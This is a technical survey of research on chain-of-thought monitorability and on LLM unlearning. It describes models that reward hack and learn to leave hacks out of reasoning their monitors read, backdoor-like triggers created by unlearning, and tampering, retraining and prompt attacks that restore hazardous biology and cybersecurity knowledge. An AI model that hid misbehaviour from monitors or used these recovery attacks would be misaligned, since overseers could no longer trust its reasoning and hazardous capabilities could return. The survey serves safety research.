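Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the fall in mentions in the other run, rather than the model simply writing less about familiar tricks as it practised them, or some other ordinary cause.

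The comparison is weaker evidence about the rise in hacking. If the tasks rewarded hacks in both runs, hacking could have increased in both, so the penalty did not necessarily cause the 26% rise. Google draws a conclusion from the comparison only about the wording. The two runs were also small and may have differed in other ways.

Reasoning can also become uninformative when the reward itself is flawed. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained several models, including OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, on rewards that favoured unwanted behaviour. Monitors that read the models' reasoning often failed to identify the hacks. The best score was 0.34, where 1 is perfect, and using a stronger monitor raised scores by only about 0.1 on average. Some models wrote reasoning that appeared to follow the instructions and then hacked in the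 answer, while others shortened their reasoning to uninformative phrases. Google's comparison run shows that mentions of hacking need not fall when there is no direct penalty, but reasoning may still become uninformative in other training.

Gemini models may also be especially prone to this problem. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that they generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. A model with less control might be less able to leave hacks out of its reasoning.

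### When the penalty and the reward conflict

In both cases, training penalised a visible sign of the behaviour but still rewarded the behaviour itself. Let r be the extra reward for misbehaving and p the penalty for showing it. Relative to good behaviour, open misbehaviour scores r − p and hidden misbehaviour scores r. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, r was 1 and p was 3, so an undetected lie scored 1 more than the truth and a detected lie scored 2 less.

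If the penalty is larger than r, the reward for misbehaving, open misbehaviour scores worse than behaving well. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the score for hidden misbehaviour, so the best policy is still to misbehave and hide it. Developers can change that only by making r zero or negative, for example by fixing the tests that a coding model has learned to cheat. Unlearning normally has no reward for misbehaving.

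The conflict gives models an incentive to conceal their lies, but training may not teach them to do so. Models trained with DPO, or with GRPO and an accurate enough detector, ended up mostly honest even though undetected lies would have scored better.

In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) developed a similar idea for written reasoning. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the reasoning. The two parts conflict when a high-scoring output requires work that high-scoring reasoning cannot describe. For example, a reward for hacking conflicts with a penalty for mentioning the hack in the reasoning.

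Other demands on the reasoning do no harm. A model rewarded for reasoning in capital letters can still describe its plan to hack the tests. Kaufmann and colleagues call such rewards orthogonal. A reward for sound reasoning steps, which they call aligned, may even help, because writing those steps pushes the model towards a correct solution.

Pairs of rewards were classified in advance as conflicting, orthogonal or aligned, and models were then trained on them in two tasks: inserting a backdoor into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Conflicting rewards made the models' reasoning much less useful to monitors, while orthogonal and aligned rewards left it informative. In the coin-flip task, even a penalty on length created a conflict, because it led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could not confidently interpret. Reasoning can therefore become harder to monitor even when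 the penalty has nothing to do with misbehaviour.

Training on conflicting rewards was also much harder. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to language models' strong tendency to write down the steps they use, and suggest that this tendency explains why some earlier experiments found no concealment despite an incentive for it. It may also partly explain why the model in Google's run still mentioned most of its hacks. If so, longer training or a stronger penalty could have led the model to hide more of them, but hacks that take many steps to plan might be hard to carry out without mentioning them.

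### Keeping penalties away from the reasoning

Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accidental run as an example of why. Google gives up a convenient training signal to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. The policy doesn't prevent hacking, which the tasks may still reward, but it removes one direct incentive for models to stop mentioning it.

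Penalising what a model admits in its final answer could still produce some of the concealment that the policy is meant to avoid. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple environments where training penalised a model for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated. The model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, even though training did not directly penalise the reasoning and the information was relevant to the task.

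Accidental penalties can also be hard to assess afterwards. OpenAI discovered that its graders had seen the reasoning of several released models during parts of their training, but it found no clear loss of monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research agreed that this evidence rules out a very large and easily measured effect. But it argued that a grader's response to the reasoning could be too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect and still strong enough to do substantial damage over training.

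## Latent adversarial training in unlearning

Unlearning does not reward a model for the unwanted output, so it avoids the conflict that led some models to lie in ways a detector missed. The model can still retain the knowledge and show it only under certain conditions. LAT might prevent this, because a search over activations can bring out knowledge that no training text does, and training can then target it. In the original experiments, LAT lowered scores on hazardous questions both before and after brief retraining, but retraining still restored much of what the models had lost. An independent test in 2025 found no such advantage.

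### Gradient ascent and RMU

Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of a text. *Gradient ascent* instead minimises log p on the forget set, which makes that text less likely. This loss has no minimum, because log p falls without limit as p approaches 0. Training also pushes the probability down harder as it falls. The model gives every possible token a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. The slope of log p with respect to the token's raw score is 1 − p, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.99 as the token's probability falls from 90% to 1%. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the text has disappeared from the output, and it can ruin the model.

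Sheshadri and colleagues minimised −log(1 − p) instead. The slope of this loss is p, so its effect on the model shrinks as the text becomes unlikely. They also trained the model as usual on Wikipedia articles and on instructions with good answers, to preserve its other abilities.

Both losses depend only on the output, so any change that lowers p satisfies them. Shankar and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent takes the weights along a new path rather than retracing the original training backwards, which leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

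RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, applies its loss inside the network. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout training. The loss is

‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α ‖M(s) − M₀(s)‖²

averaged over tokens t from the forget set and s from the retain set. M gives the activations at the chosen layer, and M₀ gives those of a frozen copy of the original model. The constants c and α were 6.5 and 1,200 in the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues. The term with c·u moves the activations on all hazardous text towards a single point, and the term with α holds the activations on other text where they were. Later layers then receive almost the same meaningless input whatever the hazardous question, so the forgotten topics work rather like a trigger.

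Training on this loss cannot change any layer after the chosen one, because those layers don't affect the loss. Any knowledge stored in them survives, as the birthdays did when Deeb and Roger ran unlearning on the wrong half of a model.

### Where the attack enters

With gradient ascent, the attack is the change δ to the activations, of size at most ε, that makes the forgotten text most likely, and training makes that text unlikely again with δ in place:

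- attack: choose δ to minimise −log p(δ)
- training: choose the weights to minimise −log(1 − p(δ))

Here p(δ) is the token's probability when the perturbation δ is applied. Suppose plain gradient ascent has cut the probability of a forgotten token from 90% to 1%. The loss and its slope are then both about 0.01, so training has almost stopped. If the attack raises the probability to 50%, the loss rises to 0.69 and the slope to 0.5, so training can make progress again.

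With RMU, the attack has the same aim, but training adjusts the weights to minimise the distance between c·u and the activations under δ. Sheshadri and colleagues got the best results by applying δ just before the RMU layer. That layer must then send hazardous text to the random point c·u even when δ has perturbed its input. The model can learn to do this more reliably without losing any knowledge.

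LAT should also offer some protection against retraining. If retraining changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW, the layer's output for an input h changes from Wh to Wh + ΔWh. The extra term shifts the activations much as δ does, so a model that withstands every shift up to size ε also withstands retraining whose effect at that layer stays within ε. But retraining changes many layers at once and can continue until the shifts exceed ε. On this reasoning, LAT should slow recovery without making it impossible.

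### Harry Potter

Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to make Llama-2 7B forget Harry Potter. They started from an existing method, "Who's Harry Potter", which trains the model on a version of the books with generic details in place of the distinctive ones. They added a loss that makes the original text less likely, and then added LAT, whose attacks make the original text more likely.

The original model scored 0.533 for familiarity with the books. After unlearning, the score was 0.042 without LAT and 0.027 with it. When the prompt included a summary of the books, LAT reduced the score from 0.116 to 0.039. With questions in Spanish, LAT reduced it from 0.038 to 0.012. When the prompt included excerpts from the books, the scores were 0.032 without LAT and 0.028 with it, too close to tell apart. LAT also lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.6% to 43.9%.

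These tests changed only the prompt. LAT stopped more kinds of prompt from eliciting the answer, including prompts in another language, but removing the knowledge and suppressing it more deeply would both have this effect. The Harry Potter results therefore don't favour either explanation.

### Relearning from two examples

The WMDP experiment did include retraining. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, to forget the papers behind WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They then briefly retrained each unlearned model on two examples from the forget set and reported the best of three scores taken during this retraining. Each figure is an average over three runs.

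The original model scored 62.5% in biology and 43.2% in cybersecurity. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores. The final column is the relearned model's score above guessing divided by the original model's.

| Topic and method | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Recovered share | Share of original score above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
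| Biology, gradient ascent | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Biology, gradient ascent + LAT | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Biology, RMU | 31.9% | 50.3% | 18.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Biology, RMU + LAT | 25.0% | 43.0% | 18.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Cybersecurity, gradient ascent | 30.1% | 42.2% | 12.1 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Cybersecurity, gradient ascent + LAT | 29.6% | 40.0% | 10.4 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
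| Cybersecurity, RMU | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU + LAT | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The average recovered share was 74.7% without LAT and 59.9% with it. Sheshadri and colleagues present this difference as evidence that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. But the average gain was nearly the same, at 15.7 points without LAT and 15.9 with it.

The recovered share fell because the models with LAT had lost more before relearning. They scored 5.5 points lower on average than the models without LAT before relearning and 5.3 points lower afterwards, so relearning raised both groups by about the same amount. This is clearest for RMU in cybersecurity, where both versions regained 6.6 points and the share fell from 0.45 to 0.35 only because LAT had lowered the score 4 points further.

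LAT's effect on general ability depended on the base method. Adding LAT to RMU lowered the MMLU score from 59.2% to 58.0%. Gradient ascent alone reduced MMLU from 59.9% to 48.0%, but with LAT the score fell only to 56.6%.

### Which measure bears on removal

The number of points regained is a poor measure of removal because it counts only the knowledge that unlearning had hidden. A method that lowered the score by two points could regain about two at most, so it would look better than any method in the table. In biology, gradient ascent lowered the score by 25.1 points and all of them were regained, which left almost nothing more to regain. With LAT, the score fell by 35.6 points, which left more room for recovery. Equal gains therefore do not show that LAT achieved nothing.

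The recovered share adjusts for how much knowledge was lost, so it can fall even when the same amount returns. It also leaves out knowledge that was still visible after unlearning. In biology, plain gradient ascent left the model 12.4 points above guessing, and a developer who wants removal would want to count those points too.

If unlearning had removed the knowledge, a model's final score should stay near 25%, apart from whatever the two examples teach it. The last column of the table measures the distance from that standard. It averages 0.80 without LAT and 0.61 with it, so LAT reduced how much knowledge the models could show after a little retraining. Every model with LAT still finished above 25%. The closest, RMU with LAT in cybersecurity, reached 31.0% with a standard error of 2 points.

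The evidence that LAT helped at all is moderate. LAT lowered the final score in all four comparisons, but with three runs each, no difference reached two standard errors. The points that were not recovered may reflect knowledge that LAT removed, or knowledge that it made too hard to recover with two examples. In the second case, longer retraining would bring the knowledge back.

Random guessing may also be too low a baseline. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. RMU with LAT reached only 43.0% after relearning. Retraining might have restored the model's use of such clues without restoring any knowledge of biology, which would make the result look more like removal. Such clues cannot explain all of the 55.4% that gradient ascent with LAT reached, so that result supports deeper suppression.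 The RMU result is consistent with either suppression or removal.

*SHRED* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, includes a control for what retraining itself teaches. It retrains its unlearned models on 40 forgotten examples and compares them with a model that never saw the forget set but gets the same retraining. Sheshadri and colleagues had no such control, so their scores combine recovered knowledge with anything the models learned from the two retraining examples, although two examples can hardly teach the content of a large set of exam questions.

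### Attacks with and without the unlearned weights

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, developed a similar method at about the same time and called it latent adversarial unlearning. They attacked a single early layer instead of several. They applied the method to gradient ascent and to negative preference optimization (NPO), which minimises

(2/β) log(1 + (P/P*)^β)

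where P is the probability of a forgotten answer, P* its probability under the original model and β a constant. At the start, NPO pushes log P down as hard as gradient ascent does, but the push fades as P falls below P*, so the model is less likely to collapse. In the hardened version, P is the highest probability that the attack can find.

The task was to make a model forget a well-known person, such as Stephen King, while keeping related facts. Yuan and colleagues scored answers by how much of the correct wording they contained. The table gives the results for Llama-3 8B.

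| Method | Forgotten facts | Related facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent, hardened | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO, hardened | 15.5 | 63.3 |

Adding latent adversarial training to unlearning made models forget the target facts much more thoroughly, but it also weakened their knowledge of related facts. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1 8B, the score on the target facts fell from 52.4 to 30.2, and the score on related facts fell by about the same proportion, from 41.4 to 24.3.

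Some of the benefit came without searching for dangerous activations. In a check on one unlearned model, adding a small random vector was enough to improve forgetting. Attacks on layers near the output made almost no difference compared with ordinary unlearning.

Yuan and colleagues then searched automatically for text that brings back the forgotten answer when added to a question. They ran the search both with the unlearned model's weights and with only the original model, which is often public. The added text raised the score by up to 15 points on models unlearned with ordinary NPO. An attacker with only the original model did nearly as well as one with the unlearned weights. Yuan and colleagues report that such attacks recovered knowledge in 55.2% of questions.

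Hardening reduced the rise in the model's score by about half when the attacker had the unlearned weights. When the attacker had only the original model, the hardened model's score stayed low however long the attacker searched. A developer who keeps the unlearned weights private therefore gets much more protection than one who publishes them.

This difference between the two attackers suggests that hardening suppressed the knowledge more deeply without removing it. If the knowledge were gone, searching with the unlearned weights should not have helped much, because no prompt can elicit an answer the model does not contain. But the search found new prompts that recovered some of the answers after hardening had blocked the old ones. Because the attacks never changed the weights, they cannot show how much knowledge remained that prompts could not elicit.

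A separate check, membership inference, uses the probability a model gives to a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. With one version of NPO, hardening raised the measure on forgotten text from 253 to 347 in Llama-3 but lowered it from 234 to 89 in Llama-3.1. Because the measure moved in opposite directions, the results support neither removal nor suppression, whichever direction indicates better forgetting.

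### Independent tests of hardened models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3 8B, including RMU with and without LAT. Three of them had also worked on the original LAT paper, but the comparison covered methods from many groups. They tried to recover the model's knowledge of hazardous biology with five attacks on the prompt and six that tampered with the activations or weights. They used the version of each method that best balanced forgetting and general ability.

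| Model | WMDP biology | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |

RMU with LAT did worse than RMU alone on every measure. The recovered share after tampering is (57 − 26) / (70 − 26) = 0.70 for RMU and (64 − 32) / (70 − 32) = 0.84 for RMU with LAT. Measured against guessing, the tampered models showed 71% of the original knowledge for RMU and 87% for RMU with LAT. In the earlier experiment on Zephyr, LAT lowered both measures.

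This does not necessarily mean that LAT makes unlearning less durable. The version with LAT had unlearned less to begin with and was slightly better at general tasks (60% against 59% on MMLU), so Che and colleagues may have been comparing weaker unlearning with stronger unlearning. Both versions also used the same settings, although LAT is sensitive to them. But the benefit of LAT clearly did not carry over to another model and a wider range of attacks.

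RMU and RMU with LAT changed only 3 of the model's 32 layers in this test. Any hazardous knowledge in the other 29 remained after unlearning, and LAT could at most have made the three changed layers better at blocking it.

Retraining reversed much of the unlearning for almost every method. For 6 of the 8, a single training step on harmless biology papers raised the score on hazardous biology questions by more than 25 points. One step on such papers could not have taught a model to answer these detailed questions, so most of the gain must have come from knowledge already in the weights. Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 points from every method that left the model usable. One method that trains against simulated fine-tuning held the score to 36%, but its models could barely write fluently.

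Che and colleagues also measured how much each attack raised the score on 65 saved versions of the unlearned models. Retraining on biology papers produced a different pattern across these versions from all the other attacks, including the attack on activations. Resistance to the attack on activations was therefore a poor guide to resistance to retraining. LAT trains only against changes to activations, which may explain why it adds so little protection against retraining.

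O'Brien and colleagues tested LAT with *circuit breaking*, a method similar to RMU. Circuit breaking moves the activations on hazardous text so that they point at a right angle to their original direction, whereas RMU moves them to a random point. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, circuit breaking worked about equally well with and without LAT, although LAT improved protection against some prompt attacks.

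Further training on Wikipedia text soon made both versions ineffective. The same training did not raise the hazardous-biology scores of models that had never learned the material, so the answers came from knowledge still in the weights, not from Wikipedia. LAT had only suppressed that knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that somebody adapting an open model to an unrelated task can restore suppressed knowledge by accident.

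O'Brien and colleagues also asked models questions about biology papers and included the abstract containing the answer in the prompt. Models that had never learned the hazardous material answered well, but models with circuit breaking did badly, with or without LAT. Since the questions required only reading, this means that circuit breaking interferes with the topic as a whole. This is an advantage for a developer worried about misuse, because it also hinders a user who looks up the hazardous material and pastes it in. However, a low score is then not evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

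### Scores below those of a model that never knew

Newer methods have improved on LAT in the usual tests. In *AGTAO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack the activations as LAT does, but they start with ordinary unlearning and add attacks only once the slope of the loss is small enough. They found that attacking earlier, while unlearning is still changing the model quickly, can destabilise training. Their method also penalises updates in which forgetting and retaining pull the weights in opposite directions.

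On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the model trained with the new method scored 25.3%, compared with 26.4% for LAT and 44.0% for the original model. The new method was also far more selective. On MMLU's ordinary computer security questions, LAT reduced the score from 65% to 46%, while the new method's model scored 68%. These results are consistent with precise removal of the hazardous knowledge, but also with a model that still has the knowledge and has learned to suppress it only on the hazardous topic.

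Results on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of invented authors, favour the gate. Developers can retrain a model without these biographies to find out what a model that never read them should score. Li and colleagues combined several measures of remaining knowledge into a single score, which was 0.91 for the original model.

| Model | Remaining knowledge on TOFU |
|---|---|
| Retrained without the biographies | 0.29 |
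| RMU | 0.14 |
| LAT | 0.05 |
| AGTAO | 0.01 |

Li and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but 0.01 is much farther from the retrained model's 0.29 than RMU's 0.14 is. A model that has never read the biographies still gets some wording right because it knows how biographies are usually written. A model that scores close to zero must be avoiding answers it could have guessed. The pattern was the same for questions about the forgotten news articles, where the retrained model scored 0.21, LAT 0.02 and the new method 0.00.

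A score below the reference shows that training has added a tendency to steer away from the topic, and stronger attacks during training seem to strengthen this tendency. Such a score does not disprove removal, because a model could avoid these answers and also have lost the knowledge. None of these scores comes from a retrained version of the unlearned model, so they don't show how much of the knowledge remains.

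The objective itself encourages this. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) studies classifiers that have forgotten certain examples but still recognise slightly altered copies of them. It defines residual knowledge as the ratio

P(unlearned model recognises the copy) / P(retrained model recognises the copy)

and the ideal value is 1, because then the unlearned model behaves like one that never saw the example. A developer normally has no retrained model and cannot compute the denominator. The proposed defence therefore simply reduces the numerator. Training of this kind has no reason to stop at a ratio of 1 and can carry on towards 0. Adversarial unlearning in language models has the same feature, since it rewards every further fall in the attack's success.

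*KUDA* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a method that, like RMU, acts on activations. Under prompts designed to recover the knowledge, its models scored below a model retrained without the forget set. The unlearning also persisted when the weights were rounded to 8 or 4 bits. Such rounding, commonly used to save memory, can cancel small weight changes and has restored forgotten knowledge in other models. The result therefore rules out suppression that depends on small weight changes, but it does not show that the knowledge was removed, because suppression that relies on larger changes would also survive rounding.

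Ideally, researchers could detect hidden knowledge without attacking each model. *The Geometry of Ignorance* tests, on three models and three topics, whether the geometry of a model's activations predicts how easily different attacks can recover unlearned knowledge. The predictions held in cross-validation only for attacks that put examples in the prompt. They were not reliable for attacks that steer the activations, which are the closest to those used in LAT.

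Developers of methods descended from RMU no longer claim to remove knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tests two variants that redirect activations in a chosen way, one of which cut Zephyr's WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%. The paper acknowledges that this may not truly erase the knowledge and that relearning can restore it. It also finds that redirecting activations can change unrelated behaviour. The same variant raised the model's score on one measure of truthfulness from 47.0 to 49.5, although forgetting biology did not require this.

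## Unlearned models that treat forgotten topics as triggers

RMU moves the activations on hazardous text to a meaningless point and holds activations on other text in place, so the model has to learn to tell the two kinds of text apart. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that this amounts to installing a backdoor, in which words from the forget set trigger confusion. Including a single such word was enough to make unlearned models fail harmless questions they could otherwise answer.

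### Unlearning in the form of a backdoor attack

An attacker installs a backdoor by training a model on poisoned examples, which pair a trigger with the attacker's chosen output, and clean examples, which have normal outputs. RMU's loss has the same two parts. The forget set corresponds to the poisoned data, the random point to the attacker's chosen output, and the retain set to the clean data. Hazardous texts already contain words that are rare elsewhere, and these can act as the trigger without anyone inserting one. Dang and colleagues stress that the model gains no malicious ability from this.

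The argument is less direct for methods such as NPO, which lower the probability of the forgotten answer and have no random target. Let z be the activations on a forgotten text, ℓ the loss on its answer and v a small random change with variance μ. Then, on average,

ℓ(z + v) ≈ ℓ(z) + (μ/2) Tr(H)

where H describes how the loss curves around z, and Tr(H), the sum of its diagonal entries, is positive if the loss curves upwards. Scrambling the activations therefore raises the loss, as NPO does, and Dang and colleagues conclude that NPO in effect scrambles activations too. But this doesn't follow from the formula, since training can also raise the loss in other ways, for example by teaching the model to refuse. They do report that a middle layer reacts less to added noise after either kind of unlearning. The better evidence for a trigger in NPO models is how they behave.

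### A forgotten word in a harmless question

Dang and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. For instance, a question about the facial nerve now had the virus as one of its four options. The right answer stayed the same, so the change should, if anything, have made the questions slightly easier. The original Zephyr-7B model's score rose from 58.4% to 59.8%.

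The table shows the results after unlearning. Adaptive RMU scales the random target to the size of the original activations, and DPO here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answer. Dang and colleagues tested NPO and DPO with two retain terms each, and the table gives the version with the larger drop for each method.

| Model | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the forget-set word |
|---|---|---|---|
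| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| NPO | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% |
| DPO | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% |

On ordinary MMLU questions, the unlearned models lost at most five points, so a standard check of general ability would have missed the problem. With the added word, the DPO model did no better than guessing. On average, models unlearned with RMU and its variants lost 23.3% of the original model's accuracy, and those unlearned with methods based on NPO and DPO lost 43.3%.

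*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) shows that pushing activations towards a random point makes the model less confident about every next token. This explains why redirected activations lead to wrong or nonsensical answers.

Phrases more typical of the hazardous documents lowered accuracy more, and so did a random target farther from zero, as we would expect if the phrases acted as triggers. The retain set, WikiText, probably contributed to the damage. Its Wikipedia articles date from 2016, before SARS-CoV-2 was named, so nothing in training kept the activations normal when that name appeared in harmless text.

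A model that had never read about the virus would probably treat the name as an unfamiliar option and rule it out. The drop therefore shows that unlearning added a reaction to the name, but not that the hazardous knowledge is still there.

*Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes how an attacker who tampers with the unlearning data can produce a model that seems to have forgotten a topic but answers questions about it when a planted cue is present. In the models of Dang and colleagues, the forgotten topic is itself the cue, and it has the opposite effect, making the model answer as if it didn't know the topic. Nearly every question a tester asks about the topic triggers this effect, so the model gets the low score that unlearning was supposed to produce. The attacker's model would also score low on this test, because the questions don't contain its planted cue.

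### Adding noise to the retained text

To make models less sensitive to forget-set words, Dang and colleagues add random noise during training. In RMU, they add it to the original activations M₀(s) that the new activations M(s) have to match, so the retain term becomes

‖M(s) − (M₀(s) + δ)‖²

where the noise δ is drawn afresh and averages zero. The noise brought the RMU model's accuracy on the altered questions from 47.3% to 52.3%, adaptive RMU's from 43.3% to 56.6% and DPO's from 24.9% to 56.0%. On average it restored 66.3% of the lost accuracy for RMU and its variants and 51.7% for the others. Scores on hazardous questions rose slightly, for example from 28.2% to 29.8% with RMU.

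It is not obvious why this works for RMU. Averaged over δ, the new term equals the old one plus a constant, so the noise does not change which weights are best. It can only change the route training takes, for instance by making each step less precise. Dang and colleagues believe the noise leads training to a region where small changes in the activations matter less.

They also estimate the probability that the noise cancels a forget-set word's effect on the loss:

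½ − (1/π) arctan[ √(η/ν) / (1 + r) ]

Here η is the variance of the disturbance the word causes, ν is the variance of the added noise, and r is the steepness of the loss with the word present divided by the steepness without it. If η = ν and r = 1, the probability is about 0.35. More noise raises the probability, but never above one half. In the experiments, too much noise reduced accuracy again. The formula assumes that the word's effect on the activations is random, but RMU trains the model to move the activations towards one fixed point.

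The remedy worked less well against longer phrases. For one variant of NPO, the gain in accuracy shrank from 25.4 points with two-word phrases to 11.2 with sixteen-word ones. RMU and its variants gained very little in these tests.

Noise weakened the trigger without removing more knowledge. Models trained with noise relearned the hazardous material faster than ordinary unlearned models and recovered more of it after harmless training on Wikipedia text. Dang and colleagues accept that the method does not erase knowledge. Dropout, a standard technique for preventing overfitting, gave a more extreme result with another version of NPO. Accuracy on the altered questions rose to 58.7%, almost the original level, but accuracy on hazardous questions was 51.9%, so the model had hardly unlearned anything.

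### Unlearning in stages

If one reaction blocks a whole topic, undoing it for a few facts should bring back the rest of the topic. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* builds on this explanation of Deeb and Roger's relearning results. It calls the blocking mechanism an *inhibitor* and proposes a training method that should produce several inhibitors instead of one.

The developer splits the forget set into parts, for example A, B and C, and unlearns them in stages:

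1. Forget A, while keeping B, C and the usual retain set.
2. Forget A and B, while keeping C and the retain set.
3. Forget all three, while keeping only the retain set.

A single inhibitor for the whole topic would fail at stage 1, because the model still has to answer questions about B and C. The model needs an inhibitor specific to A. Stage 2 can add one that covers A and B, and stage 3 can add one that covers the whole topic.

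The earlier toy model with a gate shows what should happen. Let the three parts be features a, b and c, each equal to 1, and let the outputs be

y_A = g₁g₂g₃a, y_B = g₂g₃b and y_C = g₃c.

The three stages set g₁, g₂ and g₃ to 0 in turn. Relearning B requires g₂ and g₃ to return to 1, which also restores C but leaves A blocked by g₁. The recovered share for A is 0, although the feature a has not changed.

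The researchers first tried the method on two small artificial tasks. In one, a simple classifier was trained to forget two groups of points in a plane. After ordinary unlearning, relearning group B raised accuracy on group A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, it raised accuracy on A only to 30%, but relearning A still raised accuracy on B to 96%. The barrier worked in only one direction, as in the toy model. In the other task, a one-layer language model predicted sequences of three symbols, and the barrier worked in both directions. Relearning one part raised accuracy on the other from about 33% to 77% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 52% after layered unlearning.

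They then applied the method to Zephyr-7B, dividing the WMDP questions at random into three parts. They retrained the unlearned models on some parts, using either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text about the same material, and tested them on the others. The table gives accuracy after retraining for RMU and for RMU applied in layers.

| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered, questions | RMU, text | Layered, text |
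|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

Layered unlearning helped most when the model was retrained on a later part and tested on an earlier one. After retraining on questions from C, the layered model scored close to chance on A. When it was retrained on an earlier part and tested on a later one, it mostly did worse than plain RMU. The order of the parts therefore matters, and someone who has material from A can recover more than someone who has material from C. A control that gave each part its own random target but had no stages scored 40% on A after retraining on C, so the stages were responsible for the layered model's resistance to relearning.

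Retraining on text undid much of the benefit. On average, it raised the layered model's accuracy on earlier parts by about 10 points more than retraining on questions did, and plain RMU's by about 5 points more. After retraining on text from B, the layered model scored 44% on A, only four points below plain RMU. The researchers suggest that text realigns the internal representations more directly than questions do. Layers helped less with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, but the barrier worked in both directions and text was generally not much more effective than questions.

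Some of the gain from text may be new learning, because passages on one part of biology can help with questions on another. Results on a separate dataset, the years in which world events happened, are consistent with this. The date of one event reveals little about the date of another, and the layered model scored 33% on A after training on text from B, compared with 40% after training on questions. However, plain RMU still reached 59% with text on the same dataset, so the layered unlearning was suppressing dates that the model could otherwise produce. The experiments did not include a model that never had the knowledge, so the WMDP results cannot distinguish new learning from recovery.

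If layered unlearning works through inhibitors, its success is not evidence that it removes facts. It would be exploiting, for groups of facts, the weakness that Deeb and Roger conceded in their relearning test. The layered model's score on A before any retraining also points to suppression. It scored 15%, too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be bad luck on about 245 questions. Either the model avoided right answers, which requires some knowledge of them, or it favoured a letter that was unusually rarely correct in A.

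Each stage of the method needs careful tuning, and the number of pairs of parts the model has to tell apart grows with the square of the number of parts. The researchers did not test retraining on unrelated data, which has restored hazardous knowledge in other unlearned models.

### Answers that reveal what the model was meant to forget

A model that reacts differently to a forgotten topic can also reveal what the topic is. In September 2026, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues reported in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that an outsider can work out which questions developers trained a model to forget, using only the model's written answers and some examples of questions it was meant to keep answering. This leak can be serious even if the model never gives the forgotten answer. For example, if a medical assistant refuses only when asked about one patient and HIV treatment,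 the refusal suggests that the two are connected.

They tested three unlearning methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks. When the developers had targeted a single entity or pair of entities, the researchers identified the target in every run. They then tried to reconstruct the forgotten questions. The table gives averages for each method, and its last column shows how much the model's answers still overlap with the forgotten ones, where 0 means no shared words. LUNAR redirects activations on forgotten questions to a region where the model normally says that it doesn't know.

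| Method | Forgotten questions reconstructed | Reconstructions that were correct | Overlap with forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97% | 59% | 0.23 |
| NPO | 94% | 53% | 0.04 |
| LUNAR | 78% | 80% | 0.12 |

NPO hid the answers best, but nearly all the questions could still be reconstructed. On one benchmark, its answers had no overlap with the forgotten ones, yet the researchers reconstructed 96% of the questions. DPO and NPO made models refuse a wide range of questions, so the outsider missed few forgotten questions but also collected many that the developers had not targeted. LUNAR's refusals were more selective. Models that had unlearned a link between two entities often also refused questions about the first entity's other links, which the developers had not intended.

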